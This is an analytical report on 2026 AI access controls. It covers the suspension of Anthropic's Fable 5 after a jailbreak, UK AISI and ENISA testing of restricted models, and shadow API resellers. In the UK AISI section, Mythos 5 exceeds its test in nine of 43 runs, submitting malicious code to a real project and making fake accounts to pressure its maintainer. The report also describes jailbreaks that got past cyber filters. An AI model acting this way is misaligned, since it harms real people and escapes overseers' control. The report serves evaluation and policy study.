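The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but disputed how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Exploit code can be a classroom exercise or a serious threat depending on the flaw it targets, so outsiders needed the details to judge.

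Outside researchers could not rerun Amazon's experiment while Fable was offline, and they still can't repeat it under the original conditions because Anthropic changed the filter before the model came back. Unless a researcher tried the same technique between 9 and 12 June and kept the logs, only Amazon, Anthropic and the government have direct evidence of how the first version behaved.

Anthropic's main rebuttal was easier to test. The company reported that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The order didn't cover any of these models, so a scientist in Seoul could have tested them in mid-June. But she would have needed the software and prompts from Amazon's report,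 and Anthropic's account doesn't name the software or the flaws. The prompts matter because finding a flaw is much easier when the prompt points to the faulty file than when the model has to search the whole program.

Even a successful replication would cover only the flaws in the report. Anthropic also claimed that the technique did not unlock any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. A tester could check that only by using the technique on harder targets with Fable's original filter in place. No outsider could do this during the 18 days, and the new filter largely prevents it now.

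Anthropic says its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, a claim that became testable on 1 July. If the filter missed 1% of attempts, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, so 300 blocks in a row would be fairly good evidence for Anthropic's figure. Counting the blocks is easy because Fable notifies the user of each one. But the tester again needs the technique, and a result for Amazon's exact wording may not hold for a paraphrase. She could also lose her account for making 300 attempts to get past a cyber filter. Anthropic opened a scheme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne that gives people who find such jailbreaks an approved way to submit them.

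Anthropic admitted that the new filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Outsiders can measure how often it blocks such requests, but they can measure the increase only if they have results from Fable's first three days. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms that the filters are and are not meant to prevent. A researcher who gets Fable to explain a software flaw can use the list to tell whether Anthropic would count the answer as a failure.

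The role of CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, is the hardest part to assess. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or the failure rate. When a member of Congress asked at the July hearing whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job. By Anthropic's account, however, CAISI praised safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

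Both statements could be true. A filter can be strong overall and still have a dangerous gap, or CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order. Access to Fable can't resolve this. Outsiders would need CAISI's results, including the dates of its tests.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Amazon's technique is narrower, so it doesn't contradict that claim. UK AISI's involvement makes the claim more credible than CAISI's reported verdict alone would, because a second government's testers could contradict Anthropic if it misreported their findings.

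There is little other outside evidence. The jailbreak-testing group 0DIN found 11 working bypasses on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8, before the shutdown cut its tests short. In August the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security among the models it had evaluated, but by then the model had its new filter.

### GPT-5.6 opens to American partners first

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the same time. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the first release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

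OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it released the three versions of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The companies were all based in the United States, but eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that their overseas employees could also use the models. The same day's exception for Mythos 5 worked similarly. In both cases access depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

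OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) made several claims that the professor could not check. OpenAI reported a record score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Sol, the strongest version. It also said that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing benchmark while producing about a third as much text. Although Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability because it had not produced a complete working attack on its own. Outside testers hired by OpenAI had attacked the safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month.

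The preview lasted 13 days. On 9 July OpenAI began a worldwide release through ChatGPT and the API, which let scientists in supported countries rerun Terminal-Bench. They still couldn't properly check the cyber scores through an ordinary account. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) explains that the company measured these scores with reduced safeguards, so a tester needs its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity to get close to the same conditions. OpenAI also announced further limits on "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions" but didn't name them in the announcement.

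The restriction therefore delayed checks of most benchmark claims by less than two weeks. But OpenAI used the preview to strengthen its safeguards, so anyone who measured refusals in July was testing a later system than the one OpenAI had described in June.

### The government's reasons and the criticisms

Lutnick justified the Anthropic order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* that another company had claimed a jailbreak, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national-security systems.

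This last reason differs from the others because repairing Fable's filter would not have been enough if the government needed time to protect its own computers. The controls ended after Anthropic had repaired the filter, but 18 days also fits "a few weeks", so the timing doesn't show which concern mattered more.

The best argument for the letter is that if Fable really had given any user the abilities of Mythos, months of public rule-making would have been useless. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. The need for speed also doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic so little written evidence.

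Export law was poorly suited to the purpose. It allowed the government to bar a Canadian hospital's security team, but an American criminal living in Ohio would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from Americans. Because it could not, it shut off access for everyone. Rozenshtein warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

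More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could launch a new model. In their letter of 18 June, the House members asked for the test reports behind the decision and asked whether the department had evaluated other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. If weaker, publicly available models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable would have done little for security.

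Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that the government was simply singling out Anthropic. They don't rule it out, because the government treated the two companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before launch, but it sent Anthropic an order after launch and threatened criminal penalties.

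At the July hearing, the Democrats Pramila Jayapal and Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, which he said was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

### Rules since June

An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, had already called for a voluntary system in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee in July that he expected more rules, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part in the voluntary system.

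The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, but the rule covers computing hardware. The title uses the administration's current name for AI. Exporters face new restrictions when they send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The licence requirement applies to the shipment of chips, which is plainly an export, so the rule doesn't depend on the theory that answering a prompt is also an export.

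*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some models. BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025 and had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

As of early December 2026, the US does not appear to have adopted a standing rule on which foreigners may query a frontier model, and no other order like the one in June seems to have become public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models to the public since June. But "is informed" letters are confidential, and the June letter became known within hours only because Anthropic had to explain why a popular product had become unavailable. A similar letter about a model that had not yet launched could easily go unnoticed.

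## British and EU testers' access to the most restricted models

Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, but its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, remained available only to organisations that Anthropic had approved. Two government bodies outside the United States spent much of 2026 trying to get and keep access to such models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which is based in Greece. Scientists who can't use the models themselves depend on what such bodies can test and are willing to publish.

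### The April test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave organisations access through Project Glasswing. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, puts their number at roughly 200, including the US government. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, some observers thought the arrangement was a publicity stunt. Almost nobody outside the programme could test whether they were right.

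UK AISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview and published its results in April. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. UK AISI also gave it The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts.

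Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But no earlier model had finished the attack even once, so the test was good evidence that Anthropic had not made up the new ability.

The institute also reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so UK AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model's performance was still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

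### Who kept access in June

The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older preview, and some Glasswing members kept using the preview while Anthropic's newer models were offline. Cisco, an American company that makes network equipment, and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, confirmed that they had kept it. Anthropic had invited ENISA to use Mythos but then withdrew the invitation. British officials lobbied for an exemption from the order.

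Cisco and Dragos could have rerun UK AISI's April tests, but they had no particular reason to. Glasswing gives companies a powerful tool to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and they are unlikely to spend weeks checking the supplier's claims about it. RUSI also reports that some security researchers in trusted-access schemes don't understand what kind of access they have or how far they may go in attacking the model. A tester who doesn't know which filters are on can't tell whether the model was unable to do a task or a filter stopped it.

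### UK AISI's July tests and the prompts it published

By July UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 itself, without the cyber safeguards used on Fable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

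AISI (2026) reports the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, but it has since changed how it isolates and monitors its tests.

UK AISI then published some of the prompts it had used, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done when they disclosed similar incidents of their own. The prompts instructed the model to imagine it was a security expert in a contest and to compromise three named environments. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed that the model had exceeded its assignment, but noted that it "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". Anyone who read the prompts could have added this useful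 qualification to UK AISI's finding without using Mythos.

### Mythos 5.1 and after

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its approved partners without first giving the model to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that The Next Web had not verified. According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic's figure of 245 successes in 250 attempts to attack Firefox therefore appeared before any British government tester could have checked it.

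The British government did not deny the report. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. The July incident may be a less political explanation, since a developer might reasonably hesitate to give a stronger model to a laboratory whose last test had reached real people. UK AISI did not describe its improved security until 1 October. However, OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra during the same weeks, and Anthropic's own tests had also let Claude models reach the open internet. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

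The two organisations kept working on the older model, Mythos 5. On 23 October they published separate studies of why it had behaved as it did in July.

It is unclear whether UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's launch in November. The institute wrote in its December report on OpenAI's models that it expected to test other developers' models in future. This suggests it had not yet run its hardest cyber test on Mythos 5.2, but it may have run other tests or left results unpublished.

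On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The access came after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By 10 September, Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days, but ENISA did not have it. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether ENISA has since received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

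| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Published tests in April | Unclear |
| Mythos 5 | Tested it in July, cyber safeguards off | Access confirmed in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not before launch | No access as of 10 September |
| Mythos 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before launch | Access by September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested it before launch | Unclear |

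ENISA's delay matters most for claims about safeguards and for comparisons between versions. If ENISA finds a weakness in Mythos 5, the finding is useful to organisations still running that model. But Anthropic can answer that the current model no longer has the weakness, and ENISA could not check this without access to that model.

### What privileged access buys

UK AISI's test of OpenAI's models is the best example of what a government tester can do that an ordinary customer can't. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, without the cyber safeguards, between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

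The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Testers had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy. The aim was to find out whether models could discover and exploit an attack path by themselves, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

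They could. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
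| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The success counts can't show which Astra model is more reliable, because twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and eleven out of eleven with about 76%. The newer model was clearly faster and cheaper. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

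The institute was most struck that the models got into the network by forming hypotheses about it, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its simulations before. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of the company's scale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that one criterion for that level is devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

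The test also had several weaknesses, which UK AISI disclosed. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. The next version will test these two starting points separately. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have been caught. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

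An academic group could afford to repeat this. If the medians are close to the averages, all 23 successful runs together cost less than $7,000. Getting a comparable network would be harder, but the main obstacle is the safeguards. In public use, OpenAI's models refuse many requests for help with hacking, and one refusal can end an attack that depends on dozens of steps. An outsider who failed to reproduce the result through the API would not know whether the model lacked the ability or had declined to use it. OpenAI also now monitors more of what high-risk users do, and it could easily classify someone as high-risk for spending 15 hours a run breaking into a network.

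Approval under a trusted-access scheme would only partly help. Daybreak, OpenAI's scheme for security work, offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests but is still monitored. Before launch, UK AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off altogether. OpenAI then released it with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help, so the institute's figures are for a system the public has never been able to use.

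A scientist in Nairobi who wants to know whether OpenAI's "Critical" rating is justified therefore has to rely on UK AISI. She can read its methods, see that it admitted the setup error and decide how much that error matters, but she can't rerun any of the tests. Four days of testing is also short compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, though the institute could run many attempts at once.

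### What EU law can demand

UK AISI relies on developers' permission to test their models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that such an institute "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. The EU has partly done this.

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and other information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying or when the office is investigating serious risks at EU level. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15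 million, whichever is higher.

RUSI contrasts this with the voluntary previews for the US government under the executive order of 2 June. The threshold that determines which models qualify for those previews is classified, whereas the European powers are set out in a published law and a company can challenge their use in court.

The EU sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Requested documents can show much about how a developer obtained a figure, such as which prompts it used and which runs it left out, but not what result someone else would get from running the test. The Act also protects trade secrets, so university researchers in the EU may never see the answers.

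ENISA may not have gained access to Mythos 5 through these powers, which belong to the Commission. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The powers had become enforceable about a month earlier, which may have helped, but the talks had been going on for months and OpenAI had shared its models without any public dispute. RUSI adds that developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company might well prefer to give access to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency that can't fine it.

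### Models that are not on sale in Europe

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business can count, even if the model is free and not offered to the public. If Anthropic let a single German bank use Mythos 5.1 through Glasswing, the Commission could reasonably argue that the Act applied.

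Even if no European organisation had Mythos 5.1, the Commission could argue that Anthropic has already placed it on the EU market. Fable 5.1 is on sale across the EU and has identical weights, so on this view the two are the same model. The argument is strong because the Act regulates models as well as the products built on them, and a filter is not part of the weights. Anthropic might reply that Europeans can only use the version with filters, so the risk to Europe comes from that version. But an evaluator who wants to know what happens when a filter fails has good reason to test the model without it. No court appears to have decided the point.

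The Commission's powers are much weaker over a model that has no version in Europe. It probably could not demand access to a model that a developer supplied only to American partners. The same is probably true of many models still in development, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. UK AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the system card appeared, through a voluntary arrangement with OpenAI. The Commission might have had no right to demand the model at that point.

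A developer that dislikes a demand can also keep its next model out of the EU, as Meta did with some versions of Llama because of other rules. That would be expensive for a company with many paying European customers, so the Commission has more leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic than over a company that gives its weights away.

### Guarantees between governments

The AI Act can't override an American export order. If the Commerce Department required a licence to let foreigners use a model, as it did in June, Anthropic could face a European fine for refusing access and American penalties for giving it.

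An agreement between governments could deal with that conflict. In a white paper presented in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They are mainly worried that power stations, hospitals and other critical services might lose an AI system overnight, but such guarantees could also cover testers. For example, the United States could promise that any future order would exempt a named team at UK AISI, provided the team met agreed security rules.

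Such a promise would have been valuable in June. It might not have helped in September, when the export controls had ended and Anthropic didn't supply Mythos 5.1 before launch. The US government doesn't own the model, so a promise binding only the government would leave the company free to refuse. To cover both cases, Britain would need a promise from Washington not to block access, plus either a contract with the developer or a law of its own. It would also have to trust future administrations to keep the promise.

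Woodward and Rogoyski warn the United States that unexplained restrictions push even its allies to build their own systems, as fear of losing the GPS signal helped persuade Europe to pay for its Galileo satellites. This gives Washington a reason to negotiate, but a weaker one than it had with satellites, because Woodward and Rogoyski consider it nearly impossible for Britain to compete head-on with the United States and China in frontier AI. They suggest running frontier models on British soil instead. That would protect a hospital from a sudden shutdown, but a tester would still need the developer's consent to remove the safeguards.

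### The American auditors

Six American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

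No one appears to have publicly committed to sharing the auditors' findings with foreign governments. A company could share them or publish a summary. But auditors usually report to the company that hires them, and much of what they learn about a frontier model's weaknesses would be too sensitive to publish.

The audits may also cover something different from what UK AISI examines. An auditor of internal controls checks, for instance, whether a company followed its own procedure before releasing a model. A clean report would be reassuring, but a British official still wouldn't know whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network. The results would be more useful abroad if the auditors also ran their own tests and published the methods.

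### American goodwill and the testers' skill

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He considers any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testers that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that British rules on online speech were part of the problem. If he is right, a tester could lose access over a dispute unrelated to its work.

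The reply is that developers get skilled testing in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. The British government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that its testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body. UK AISI's work in 2026 supports the claim that it is good at testing, though the government was praising its own institute and a large team isn't necessarily a skilled one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment published in July, included a test of whether the Chinese model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

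A developer can use that skill to find problems before its customers do. It may also want a credible outsider to confirm that a model is as capable as the developer claims, particularly when it asks customers to accept tight restrictions. Neither benefit was enough to get UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, and American testers can offer some of the same help without the political complications. McBride's argument is therefore strongest for a developer trying to repair its relations with Washington, as Anthropic was after June.

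It fits OpenAI less well. On 28 September UK AISI published an evaluation showing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Six weeks later OpenAI gave the institute pre-launch access to GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

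## What researchers without official access do instead

A scientist in Wuhan or Tehran can read UK AISI's test reports, but she has no obvious way to get the institute to run her own experiment. The best-documented alternative is to access a model through an unofficial reseller, known as a shadow API. She can also study an open-weight model, find a co-author in a supported country, or rely on other people's tests.

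### Resellers in published research

Switching to a shadow API takes little work. A researcher with a program written for OpenAI's API changes the web address it calls, keeps the model's name and pays the reseller. The new address stays in the code, and many scientists publish their code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used those addresses to find papers that depended on shadow APIs.

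They began with papers accepted in 2024 by ICLR and ACL, leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half of the 4,183 papers had public code, and 92 of those projects used a language model through an API. Of these 92, 21 (23%) called at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, added any new services to its list, and repeated the search until it found no more. It identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them in peer-reviewed venues. Most of these papers' authors worked in regions with restricted access, such as China.

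The total of 187 is probably too low, because the search could find only public code. However, an address in the code doesn't show which of a paper's results came from the service. Zhang and colleagues did not name the papers and do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. They have been writing to the authors to suggest checking the service or rerunning the affected experiments on an official API.

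Buyers usually know little about the seller. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four services had shut down by the time the audit was published. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran one of the 17, and its catalogue listed the source of some models as unknown. Another service drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly labelled some of its options as distilled or degraded.

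### Three services against the official APIs

Between September and December 2025 the team compared three popular services, which it called A, E and H, with the official APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It sent the same questions to each and repeated every test three times.

The most striking gap was on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three services. Chance can't explain this difference. In the first run, the model got 619 questions right through the official API but wrong through service A, and 22 the other way around. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services.

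Other models did much better. On MedQA, GPT-5 mini and the official version were both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of questions. Service E lost less than three points on average in mathematics and science. A researcher could therefore buy nearly correct results or useless ones from the same service, depending on the model she chose.

The team also tested safety, using harmful requests and several known jailbreaks. A separate model scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for very harmful. With FlipAttack, a jailbreak that writes the request backwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the three services, so a researcher using any of them would have concluded that the model was safer than it was.

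GPT-5 mini, however, looked more dangerous through service A when the attacker encoded the request as a string of letters and digits, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.02 through the official API. Zhang and colleagues point out that the score doubled, but on a set of 100 requests, two or three answers could account for the difference. They have much better evidence that shadow APIs can make a model look safer than that these services can make it look more dangerous.

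### Identifying a model from its answers

A customer can't see which model a reseller is running, but models differ recognisably in how they answer. A model asked to pick a random number from a list tends to pick certain numbers more often than others, and those numbers vary from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these differences to build a test. They put simple multiple-choice questions to the official API and the reseller many times and compared how often each answer came up.

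Suppose the official model returns 7 in 30 of 50 tries and the reseller's model returns it in 10 of 50. If both were the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons. The full test uses five such questions and 250 requests to the reseller, which cost less than five cents for the models that Miao and colleagues priced.

*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model using obscure facts that the model reliably gets right or wrong. In its trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an official API with itself.

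For the shadow API audit, Zhang's team used a tool called LLMmap. It sent questions that different models tend to answer differently, turned the answers into a list of numbers and found the closest match among 60 reference models. The team tested 24 endpoints, each of which was one model on one service. In the table, a weak match means that the closest model was the advertised one but the endpoint's answers were unusually far from the official version's.

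| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5 mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek Chat | Another DeepSeek version | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
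| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Match | DeepSeek Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the check. Some look like fraud. Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma 2 9B are small open-weight models that cost very little to run, and service A charged the full official price for GPT-5.

The team also ran the tool on six endpoints whose real models they knew, to measure its error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. If all 24 commercial endpoints had served the advertised model, the expected number of false alarms would have been less than one, so the failures as a group are strong evidence that something was wrong.

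Individual results are less certain. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one. Service H, for example, would have lost money selling GPT-5 at the price of GPT-5 mini, unless it got GPT-5 unusually cheaply. These four failures may reflect errors in telling closely related models apart rather than fraud.

The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. On AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics contest, the two suspicious endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly have done that. LLMmap can only identify models in its library, so the endpoints may have been running a different model that resembles GLM-4-9B.

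A mismatch can also occur when the reseller is running the right model. Miao and colleagues found that changing the model's settings or standing instructions was sometimes enough to make it fail their test. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a dishonest reseller can also pass by cheaply training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

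A model can pass the identity check and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, though only weakly on one, and still lost more than half of its MedQA score. The auditors suspect that the services ran the real model but reduced or switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. That might also explain the lower harmfulness scores, since a model that reasons less may fail to decode a request written backwards. But it is odd that the score fell by almost exactly the same amount on three separately run services. The services may have bought from the same supplier, or the auditors' requests may have reached the model with different settings through the resellers than through Google.

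### A published refusal rate, checked through a reseller

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of one kind of harmful request. A team in an unsupported country writes 1,000 such requests and sends them through a shadow API.

In the first case, the developer's figure is right, but the service sends 300 of the requests to a cheaper model that refuses only 70% of them. The real model refuses 665 of the other 700, and the cheaper one refuses 210. The team counts 875 refusals, or 87.5%, with a sampling error of about two points either way, and wrongly reports that the developer exaggerated. Sending 10,000 requests would reduce the sampling error, which would make the team more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

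In the second case, the developer has exaggerated. The true refusal rate is 88%, so the model would answer 120 of the requests. But the reseller runs its own filter, perhaps because it fears losing the accounts it resells, and the filter blocks 70 of those answers. The team therefore counts 950 refusals and wrongly confirms the developer's claim.

Resellers can change how often a model refuses requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers in autumn 2026 and put harmless questions to Claude Opus 5. One service refused 29 of 135, compared with one refusal through the official API. A first round of tests 11 to 18 days earlier had found no significant difference for that service, so a check only at the start of a study would have missed the problem. Five services also counted far more input tokens than the official API did when the team sent both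 the same request, with a surplus of between 4,200 and 60,000. The surplus could come from hidden instructions added to each prompt or from inflated billing.

A reseller may also cut off a team that tests refusals. In both rounds, one service disabled the researchers' keys after the model refused a request on safety grounds, and Wu and colleagues don't know why.

The shadow API audit recommends checking the service before a study, repeating short checks throughout, and publishing the service's address and raw answers. The checks compare the service's answers with trustworthy ones from the official API, which an excluded researcher can't get on her own. A colleague abroad could supply them, and a stored fingerprint of the official model can be used for many audits, but it goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

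### How far the audit's findings reach

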